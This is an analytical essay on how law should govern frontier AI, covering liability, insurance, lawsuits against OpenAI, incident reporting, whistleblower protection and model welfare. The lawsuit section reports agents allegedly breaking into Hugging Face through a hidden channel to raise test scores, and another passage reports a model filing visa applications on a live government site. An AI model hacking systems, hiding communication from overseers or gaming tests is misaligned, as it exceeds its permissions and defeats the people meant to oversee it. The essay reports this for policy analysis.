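The balance differs greatly between the dangers from AI:

| | A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | An AI agent breaks into a company's computers | A model helps someone start a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer, which has the conversations | The developer | Partly the government, which has secret research on weapons |
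| Can the developer pay in full? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Would victims sue? | Some families would, though causation is hard to prove | Perhaps, if the company notices | Perhaps not, since nobody may be able to trace the model's part in it |
| Which system is cheaper to run? | Courts, if such cases are rare | Courts, if such cases are rare | Courts, but the saving is trivial next to the harm |

Liability looks adequate for many injuries to individual users but badly inadequate for a pandemic. A legislature can use both liability and regulation. Shavell (1984) showed in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that neither alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators lack knowledge and some injurers escape paying, and that using both is generally better. Regulation can then set a modest minimum standard, and the threat of a lawsuit gives unusually dangerous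 companies a reason to do more.

### A safeguard that the firm won't buy

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $400 million safeguard would remove the danger completely. The expected harm is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so society comes out $600 million ahead if the firm buys the safeguard. But the firm can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its expected liability is 0.1% of that, or $100 million, and it has no financial reason to spend $400 million on the safeguard. This can happen without any malice at the firm, and shareholders might even complain if the managers did buy the safeguard.

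The leading developers are worth more than $1 trillion, enough on paper to pay, but most of that value is expected future profits, which a catastrophe would probably wipe out. Small firms are a worse problem. One worth $2 billion would have an expected liability of only $2 million in the same example and would also be exempt from the heavier duties that California's frontier law imposes only on larger companies.

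Insurance could change the firm's decision. If the law made the firm insure against the whole $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $1 billion without the safeguard and nothing with it, so the firm would buy the safeguard. Cover of more than $300 billion would also be enough, because the safeguard would then save the firm more than $300 million in premiums and $100 million in its own expected losses. The insurer would have to check that the safeguard was in place. The main difficulty is that it would also need enough money to pay the claim. In 2024 insurers worldwide bore roughly $140 billion in losses from all natural disasters.

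American nuclear law partly addresses this by pooling liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, the operator of a large reactor site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion, and Congress capped their liability at roughly that amount. Suppose five AI developers worth $100 billion each made a similar arrangement without the cap. A catastrophe caused by one would cost the group $500 billion, so the $400 million safeguard would save them $500 million on average. The careless firm's share of that saving would be only $100 million, so the others would need a way to make it buy the safeguard.

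In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposed punitive damages for near misses, when a model does harm small enough to compensate but its failure shows that it could have caused a catastrophe. Punitive damages are paid on top of compensation, and courts normally use them to punish malice or recklessness.

Suppose that without the safeguard the firm also has a 2% chance of a smaller accident of the same kind, which would do $50 million of damage. In a catastrophe the firm would leave $900 billion unpaid, so its expected liability is $900 million too low. If a court would add $45 billion ($900 million divided by 2%) to the compensation for the smaller accident, the firm would expect to lose about $1 billion without the safeguard, and would buy it.

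American courts would almost certainly refuse to award $45 billion. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one would be 900 times the $50 million in compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $450 million, which adds only $9 million to the firm's expected loss. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had not happened, and it would be no better at this than a regulator. Weil's idea is still useful for moderate risks, where a much smaller multiple would be enough.

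**A prior rule** would require the safeguard. Disobeying it would save the firm a net $300 million, so if inspectors caught half of all offenders, the fine would have to exceed $600 million to deter it. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference. A power to stop the release would work better, because the firm could not pay a fine and release anyway. But officials would have to choose the right safeguard. If they required a useless one at the same price, society would lose $400 million and be no safer.

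### Prices and sanctions

A legislature that penalises some conduct must also decide whether it wants less of the conduct or none at all. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something the law permits, from a sanction, which the law imposes for doing something it forbids. For example, a parking fee is a price and a parking fine is a sanction, although a rich driver may treat both as prices.

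The difference shows when a company narrowly misses a legal standard. Suppose a law requires 14 days of testing and a company stops after 13. If the law uses a price, the company pays only for the small extra harm that the missing day is likely to cause. If it uses a sanction, the company faces the whole penalty. According to Living Economics, a teaching website that summarises Cooter's article, this jump is why most people obey a reasonable rule backed by a reasonable penalty, so the exact size of the penalty matters less than choosing the right standard.

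Lawsuits can act as a price or a sanction, depending on the liability rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm even if it was careful, so the payment is like a price. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below the legal standard, which makes the payment more like a sanction.

Cooter advised using prices when officials can measure the harm better than they can identify the right conduct, and sanctions in the opposite case. Prices suit ordinary mistakes by useful products. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, a court can value the files, and nobody wants developers to stop selling coding agents. A tax to share the gains of AI (Norm 12) is also closer to a price, since it isn't meant to prevent the profits.

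Help with mass-casualty weapons and sexual images of real people (Norms 1 and 7) call for sanctions, because a legislature wants to prevent both entirely and could not put a sensible price on them. Duties to test, report incidents and protect whistleblowers (Norms 2, 4 and 5) also call for sanctions. One missing report may do no measurable harm, but a company that could buy its way out of reporting would do so when the report mattered most. If a sanction is too small, companies can still treat it as a price, as parents did with the fine at the Haifa day-care centres.

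Neither liability after harm nor rules set in advance work well for Norm 10, on the pace of automated research, because officials can't yet measure the harm from going too fast or identify the right speed.

### The cases so far

Plaintiffs are already testing how much liability can do. These are the main cases in American courts:

| Case | Claims | Defence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology v. OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke California's anti-hacking law when they broke into Hugging Face | The suit is "completely without merit" | Pending |
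| Eight states v. OpenAI, October 2026 | OpenAI deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and the product harmed children and adults | OpenAI has strong protections for young users, and no system is perfect | Pending |
| Raine v. OpenAI, August 2025, and similar suits | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death | The user misused the product | Pending |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies, October 2024 | Much the same, over the death of Sewell Setzer III | The chatbot's output is protected speech | Settled in January 2026 |

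The Hugging Face case is narrower than the class action Duball describes. A single nonprofit brought it, and Hugging Face is not a party. The nonprofit seeks no damages and asks only for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). According to the complaint, OpenAI ran its hacking tests without the filters meant to stop dangerous cyber activity. About 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack, looking for data that would improve their test scores.

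The nonprofit argues that it may sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but a judge might find the connection weaker here. If the case fails on this point, the courts might never decide whether OpenAI broke the law. Hugging Face could still sue, but it may not want to because its business depends on AI developers.

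The suit also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. Its main provision bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The federal SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for some unintended actions of their models.

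AB 316 removes one defence, but the plaintiff must still prove the case. The anti-hacking law applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission, and OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing until afterwards. AB 316 may not exclude that argument, because it concerns what the company knew. A negligence claim would avoid this problem, because it would depend on whether running such tests without the filters was careless. But negligence claims usually need a plaintiff who suffered damage.

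The states' suits have fewer such obstacles. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies for the whole industry. Florida's attorney general had filed the first such case in June, under common law and the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices.

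Consumer-protection law partly solves the problem of victims who do not sue. A grieving family has to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, while a state can often win by showing that a company misled the public. These cases can also cost companies large sums. States used similar claims to win $942 million from Meta, Newsroom America reports. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts Meta's settlement over children's safety at $18 billion.

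### Is a chatbot a product?

Families who sue a chatbot's developer over a death want the court to treat the chatbot as a product. A manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries from some kinds of defect, so the family would not always have to prove negligence. If the court treats the chatbot as a service, they usually do have to prove it, and if the court treats its replies as speech, the First Amendment may protect the developer.

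In May 2025, the judge in the Setzer case let product liability claims proceed if they were about defects in the Character.AI app, such as its lack of age checks, but not if they were about the ideas its characters expressed. Other judges need not follow this ruling.

The suits against OpenAI should test the same distinction. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists strict liability and negligence claims by the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, over ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes another suit, over the suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, in which the plaintiffs blame changes introduced with GPT-4o. California's courts have since put ChatGPT injury cases into one coordinated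 proceeding, according to Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, which should make rulings more consistent.

Claims about a chatbot's design seem stronger than claims about the ideas it expresses. A developer chooses whether its chatbot flatters users, remembers their troubles or ends a conversation about suicide, much as a carmaker chooses where to put the fuel tank. But design is hard to separate from ideas when the alleged defect is that the chatbot agreed with a suicidal person.

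Developers may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* (Brown, 2026) lists it among the main defences in these cases. The law fits chatbots poorly because the developer's own model writes the reply.

Harm to people who never used the chatbot raises a further difficulty. Brown reports that in May 2026 the family of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University sued, claiming that ChatGPT had helped the alleged gunman plan it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that plaintiffs are applying familiar doctrines to a new kind of injury. Courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime, so the case may depend on whether OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of planning and stopped it.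 The same argument would arise over an engineered pandemic, on a far larger scale.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares in the United States must tell investors what could go wrong. In Anthropic's October filing, 93 of the 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Page counts are weak evidence of danger, since lawyers list every risk they can think of to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits.

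Anthropic warned that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents' actions and that the legal framework for these claims was uncertain, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Anthropic's agents can have deep access to a customer's systems and run for days at a time. Ortutay quotes a warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

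Anthropic came close to describing the judgment-proof problem when it told investors that its insurance might not give "sufficient coverage" for the scale of harm an AI incident could cause, and that there might be no single insurer with the capacity to provide it (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also disclosed a demand for information from the FTC, uncapped promises to cover others' losses, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully pay for (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance fell short even for a lawsuit over books, a much more ordinary risk than an engineered pandemic.

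According to Sellers, Anthropic asked for mandatory checks on AI in November, when it delayed training its next model. That is consistent with what it told investors, since a company that cannot insure against its worst accidents has reason to want a rule that prevents its rivals' worst accidents.

### The case for relying on the courts

The best argument for relying on courts is that they judge what has happened. A legislator in 2023 would have had to guess how chatbots might harm people, whereas a judge in the Raine case can read the conversations. *For All Issues So Triable*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, compares this with OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment", under which the company releases gradually more capable systems so that society can learn from experience. Courts likewise build up rules one case at a time, and a bad ruling by one judge does less damage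 than a bad national statute.

Lawsuits also bring out information. Once a case gets past its early stages, the plaintiff can usually demand internal emails and test results and question employees under oath. The threat of a suit also covers dangers that legislators have not thought of, because a duty of reasonable care is not limited to risks listed in a statute.

Some evidence suggests that lawsuits change what companies do. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August 2026, a year after the Raines sued. But California and New York had passed their chatbot laws by then, and bad publicity may have mattered as much as the lawsuit or the laws, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuit contributed.

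Courts are also slow. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, his mother sued that October, and the companies settled in January 2026, without a verdict or binding precedent. Several generations of models came out in the meantime. Judges can also seal the documents a plaintiff obtains, which limits what others can learn from a case. These problems don't justify keeping injured families out of court, but they are a reason not to make lawsuits the only check on developers.

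Court cases in the next year or two could strengthen either side. If a jury found a chatbot's design defective, an appeals court upheld the award, and other developers changed their products before facing trials of their own, that would be good evidence that liability can handle injuries to users without much new law. The case for rules set in advance would be stronger if judges decided that chatbots are not products, if developers settled every strong claim in secret, or if the Hugging Face suit failed because nobody with a right to sue was willing to do so.

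A verdict in a chatbot case could not show that liability prevents catastrophes, because the award would be small enough for the developer to pay. Insurance prices are better evidence. Insurers were wary of AI in 2025 and have become more so since. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) found growing interest in policies that exclude AI, and *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for the government to help build an insurance market for AI.

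A legislature could leave more to liability if insurers began to offer developers hundreds of billions of dollars of cover and charged much less to those with better safeguards. Even a smaller market would give regulators an estimate of risk that they now lack, from insurers who would lose money if it were too low. Suppose an insurer charged $50 million a year to pay out $10 billion after a specified kind of AI disaster. The premium is 0.5% of the payout and includes a margin for costs and profit, so the insurer must think the chance of such a disaster is below one in 200 a year. If every insurer refused to offer cover at any price, regulators would learn less, because the insurers might consider the risk too high or might have no idea what it is.

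## Twelve norms under each test

People who disagree about the theory of law often agree about particular norms. The table shows whether each position would have the law enforce a norm, or at least the part of it that a statute could state. The moralist column shows whether a breach would be a public wrong in Duff's sense. The restraint column gives the view of people who would leave most norms to professions, markets and companies.

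| Norm | Harm | Moralist | Rights | Risk | Restraint | Law anywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapons | Yes, for detailed help | Yes | Yes, as an unfair gamble with lives | Yes | Often, if narrow | Partly, in the EU |
| 2. Testing | Yes, if the danger is grave | Yes, as recklessness | Yes | Yes | No, use auditors and insurers | EU |
| 3. Safety framework | Only to prevent later harm | Weak case | Weak case | Yes, it costs little | No, publish voluntarily | California |
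| 4. Incidents | Only to prevent later harm | Yes, hiding a danger is dishonest | Partly, victims need to know | Yes | Divided | EU and California, narrowly |
| 5. Whistleblowers | Yes, dismissal injures them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | EU and California |
| 6. Model weights | Yes, as negligence | Weak case | Partly | Yes | No, self-interest is enough | EU |
| 7. Sexual images | Yes, of real people | Yes, even of fictional children | Yes, of real people | Yes | Yes, as a targeted law | EU and US |
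| 8. Manipulation | For minors, and against deception | Yes | Yes | For minors | Use consumer law | EU, California, New York |
| 9. Disclosure | Only where someone is deceived | Against lying | Partly | Weak case | No, leave it to buyers | EU and California |
| 10. Pace of AI research | Weak case | No, the polls fall short | Weak case | Perhaps, but the odds are unknown | No | No |
| 11. Cruelty to models | Only if models can suffer | Perhaps | Only if models can suffer | Cheap precautions only | No | No |
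| 12. Sharing the gains | No | No agreement on what is fair | Partly, in return for risk | No | No | Only general tax and competition law |

The last column overstates how much officials enforce. The EU's ban on nudification tools is only days old, and the deadline for older systems to mark their output passed at the same time (McCann FitzGerald, *AI Act Round-Up*). For general-purpose models, the AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

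### Where the positions meet and where they part

Norm 5, on staff who raise alarms, Norm 7, on images of real people, and a narrow version of Norm 1, on weapons, have support in every column, but for different reasons. If a company fires an engineer for reporting a danger, a follower of Feinberg sees a wrongful injury to her career, and a moralist sees a punishment for honesty. Someone applying the risk test wants the early warning. A sceptic of regulation may like a rule that needs no inspectors. Cass Sunstein described such cases in 1995 as "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right, as legislatures do when they pass most laws.

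On Norms 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9, most positions accept some legal duty but disagree about which one.

Norms 10, 11 and 12 divide the positions more deeply. The dispute over the pace of research is largely about how likely a catastrophe is, and the dispute over cruelty is largely about whether a model can suffer, so better evidence could narrow both. Evidence would do less to resolve the dispute over Norm 12, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about what a fair share is. The same is true of sexual images of fictional children, since a moralist would ban them even if a perfect study found no victims.

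### One incident, six legal forms

Incident reporting shows how much depends on the form. When an Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on a live State Department website, nobody was hurt. Different kinds of law would have had very different effects:

- **A disclosure duty that depends on injury.** This is California's approach, and Anthropic would have had nothing to report.
- **A condition of government contracts.** A bipartisan Senate bill would have the defence secretary set reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Anthropic would have had to report only if it held such contracts and the requirements covered this kind of event.
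- **Liability.** The department processed none of the applications, so it had little damage to sue over.
- **A duty of care.** In September, Senate negotiators were debating whether companies should have to demonstrate reasonable precautions, as Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reports. Officials would then have had to decide whether giving a test model access to the live internet was careless.
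- **A licence.** The regulator could have held up Anthropic's next model until the company explained what had happened.
- **A ban on testing agents on the live internet.** This would have prevented the incident, but developers would then learn how their agents behave there only after customers had them.

Politicians who share an aim also choose different forms. On the same day in October, a House Democrat published a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither plan can replace the other, because lawsuits work best for injuries small enough to compensate.

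For the visa applications, the mildest rule that would reliably have led to a report is a disclosure duty that lists the event itself as reportable, whether or not it injures anyone.

A legislature also has to decide who sees the report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, on the ground that they could threaten public safety. From January 2027 the emergency office must publish annual anonymised totals. Because the law covers so few companies, a total of one or two incidents will either reveal which company was involved or give readers almost no information. Software security has a better practice, in which researchers announce that a flaw exists but withhold the technical details until it is fixed. A legislature could do the same by having the date, the company and the kind of incident published promptly, and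 the method later or never.

### An order of questions

The tests and the evidence on enforcement suggest asking five questions about any norm, in this order:

1. Does the norm protect other people, either from injury or from being wronged? If not, leave it to conscience.
2. Do developers keep it when no law makes them? If they all do, and have good reason to continue, leave it alone.
3. Can a legislature state the duty, and can an inspector detect a breach? If not, work on the measurement first.
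4. Would compensation after the harm be enough? If so, leave it to the courts.
5. What is the mildest legal form that would work?

This order favors some views over others. Moralists will object to the first question because it removes conduct that is merely vile. People who fear a catastrophe will worry that the second means waiting for a company to misbehave, but Shavell's analysis offers a way to predict from a company's incentives which norms it will break. A norm that fails the third question may still support a lawsuit if a breach injures somebody, because courts can judge some conduct that no statute could define beforehand.

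**Weapons.** Norm 1 clearly protects others. Some developers have kept it to their own disadvantage, as Anthropic did when it added protections to Claude Opus 4, but one careless company is enough to cause a disaster. If each of ten developers independently had a 95% chance of keeping adequate safeguards for a year, the chance that all ten would do so would be only about 60%.

"Never help a killer" is too vague for a statute, but a law could require safeguards that withstand a set number of hours of attack by examiners who know the relevant biology or chemistry. California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a useful limit by excluding information that is already public in a similar form. Compensating victims afterward would not be enough, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

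The mildest legal form likely to work is a conduct rule requiring the safeguards, together with a power to stop a release that fails the test. A disclosure duty would let a company follow a weak plan, and a licence for every model would burden many harmless ones. Models with published weights need stricter treatment, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Examiners would have to test such a model without them, and for the most dangerous capabilities the rule would amount to a ban on publishing the weights.

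**Labelling.** Norm 9 has two parts, which get different results under the tests. A person who confides in a chatbot she thinks is human has been deceived, so a duty to disclose that it is a machine protects her. Companies that use chatbots for sales or companionship have a reason to hide this. The duty is easy to state, and an inspector can check compliance by starting a conversation. Few people would sue over such a small loss, so liability is not enough. A disclosure duty, the mildest form on the list, should be enough.

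The case for labelling all AI-made content is weaker. A reader who enjoys a poem without knowing that AI wrote it has usually lost nothing. Labels are also hard to enforce, because users can crop an image or paraphrase a text, and people running a downloaded model can turn labelling off. Incomplete labelling might even help forgers, since people who expect labels may trust a fake without one.

The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the EU requires both parts. Providers must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect, and those who publish deepfakes of real people or events must disclose them. The machine-readable mark is a reasonable compromise because it does not require a visible label on every poem. It will probably work better for images than for text, which is easier to rewrite.

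More than half of US states restrict deceptive AI-made campaign media or require disclaimers on it, but federal judges have blocked the laws in California and Hawaii, which went beyond labels, because they could suppress parody, as Curl and Rozenshtein note.

### Protecting staff who raise alarms

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

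In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, so the burden of proof matters a great deal.

Under California's law, once the employee shows that her warning probably contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. California also requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors every quarter.

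The protection is narrow. Any employee can safely report a breach of the law, but only those whose jobs involve the risk of critical incidents can safely report a danger that breaks no law, and that danger must reach the law's threshold for a catastrophe. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that New York's general whistleblower law covers a serious danger to even one person. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to attack models and find weaknesses. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes some of the narrowing to late amendments. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, about 0.5% of what Kokotajlo stood to lose, though an employee can also sue for damages.

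The EU protects more kinds of worker. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu lists contractors and suppliers among the people it protects. Workers can write to the AI Office through a secure online tool and should hear what it did within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. But the directive concerns breaches of EU law, so it offers less help to someone worried about a danger that is legal.

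The best text so far is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced. It would protect a worker who reports a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. It would cover contractors and former staff. A worker who won a claim would get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recounts that Congress has passed similar laws for single industries, including one for nuclear workers in 1978. In June 2026 two of the sponsors offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment was still pending when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

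The Senate bill protects warnings to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to the press or to state and city legislatures. Leaving out the press is defensible, since a public warning could reveal trade secrets or a method for making a weapon, but leaving out legislatures is harder to defend when states have passed the main American laws on frontier AI. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could escape human control. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes lawmakers calling for new rules in response. The speaker of New York's City Council then asked him to testify at a hearing on AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Someone who gave the same testimony while still employed would have no clear protection under the bill.

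Under such laws, a company may hesitate to dismiss a poor employee who has filed a complaint. Banks and nuclear plants have operated with this drawback for decades.

### Cruelty to models

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (CBS News) reports that the ban applies only to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose, and not to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or model testing. Anthropic enforces the ban mainly by letting Claude end the conversation, and the policy does not mention banning users, according to *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026).

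The ban took effect on 12 November. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that how they are treated matters for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He opposes work on model welfare as premature and dangerous, partly because it could feed users' delusions about chatbots and start new disputes over AI rights.

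Another objection is that training models to defend their own interests might be reckless because it could make them harder to control, whether or not they are conscious. But this is an objection to a way of training models, and a company could use separate software to end abusive conversations without teaching the model anything about its welfare. The objection is much stronger against a statute that let a model, or someone acting for it, resist the model's shutdown.

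Chesterman (2023), in *From Ethics to Law*, observes that it is a crime to torture a chimpanzee but not a computer. He expects that as lifelike robots become common, people will come to see harming them as wrong in itself, and that animal cruelty laws will at first be the closest model. He also sees a weakness in the comparison, because setting fire to a lifelike robot would upset people more than deleting its operating system. Their sympathy depends on how the robot looks, which is a poor guide to whether it can suffer.

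Animal cruelty laws have two traditional reasons behind them. One, associated with Immanuel Kant, is that people who are cruel to animals become cruel to each other. Researchers could test whether the same is true of people who are cruel to chatbots, but the long argument over violent video games suggests that any effect would be hard to find. The better reason is that animals suffer. In 2022 the British Parliament extended its official recognition of animal sentience to crabs and octopuses, after a review of the scientific evidence on points such as whether the animals have pain receptors and whether they will put up with an injury to get something they want.

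Nobody can yet carry out an equally convincing review for AI. A model has no pain receptors, and it learned how people describe pain from human writing, so its claims to be in pain are weak evidence either way. A legislature therefore could not say which practices to forbid, and Norm 11 fails the third question in the order above.

Any future law against cruelty to models would need Anthropic's exception for testing. Examiners deceive and pressure models to see how they behave, so a broad statute could outlaw the tests that Norm 2 requires.

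### Sharing the gains

Some statements of AI ethics call for a fair distribution of AI's benefits. Chesterman thinks this is more about how people deploy AI than what it should be able to do. A developer can make a model safer by changing it, but can't make the distribution of its profits fairer that way.

This is one reason governments usually pursue the aim through tax. Another is that much of the gain never reaches the developer. If a bank pays $10 million for access to a model and cuts its wage bill by $100 million, the developer gets at most a tenth of the gain. A duty on developers alone would miss the rest, as well as chip makers and data centre landlords. A tax on profits applies to all of them, and tax offices already have definitions, inspectors and an appeals process. Taxation also lets elected representatives decide who should receive the money.

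Several American proposals go beyond ordinary taxes. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that the government might take about 3% of the revenue from each use of a model. The same year Senator Mark Kelly proposed that AI companies pay into a fund to retrain workers and build infrastructure, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies.

Amodei's levy would be easy to administer, but at present it would distribute very little money. A 3% levy on a company with $50 billion in revenue would raise $1.5 billion, or about $4.40 per American. If the industry's revenue reached $5 trillion, the levy would raise about $440 per American. Customers, including hospitals and schools, would pay part of it through higher prices, and even a company that was losing money would owe it. A robot tax is hard to define, because it is unclear whether, for example, a spreadsheet that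 replaces three clerks is a robot. Taxing profits avoids both difficulties, though companies whose assets are mostly software can easily report their profits in low-tax countries.

Competition law instead spreads the gains through lower prices. If several companies sell similar models, none can charge much more than its costs, so users keep most of the benefit. In a January 2025 study, FTC staff warned that partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers could lock developers in and deprive rivals of computing power and talent. But low prices do little for an illustrator who has lost her income. More competition also makes it harder for developers to slow down together.

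States have tried a few narrower measures. Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives artists rights over AI copies of their voices, which lets them bargain for a share. SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, to give researchers and others outside the big companies access to expensive chips. A 14-member consortium is due to report on its design by 1 January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if legislators fund it. Curl and Rozenshtein consider more comprehensive legislation on AI's economic effects unlikely in the near future.

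National taxes have a serious gap. An American levy would give nothing to the farmer in Malawi who shares the risk of an engineered pandemic, and the argument from fair risk-taking is strongest for people like him. A duty on developers could reach him, for example by requiring them to license medical discoveries cheaply in poor countries. AstraZeneca made a comparable promise in 2020, when it agreed to sell its Covid vaccine without profit during the pandemic. No legislature seems to be considering such a duty for AI. It would probably need a treaty, since a country that imposed it alone would be charging its own companies for a benefit that went abroad.
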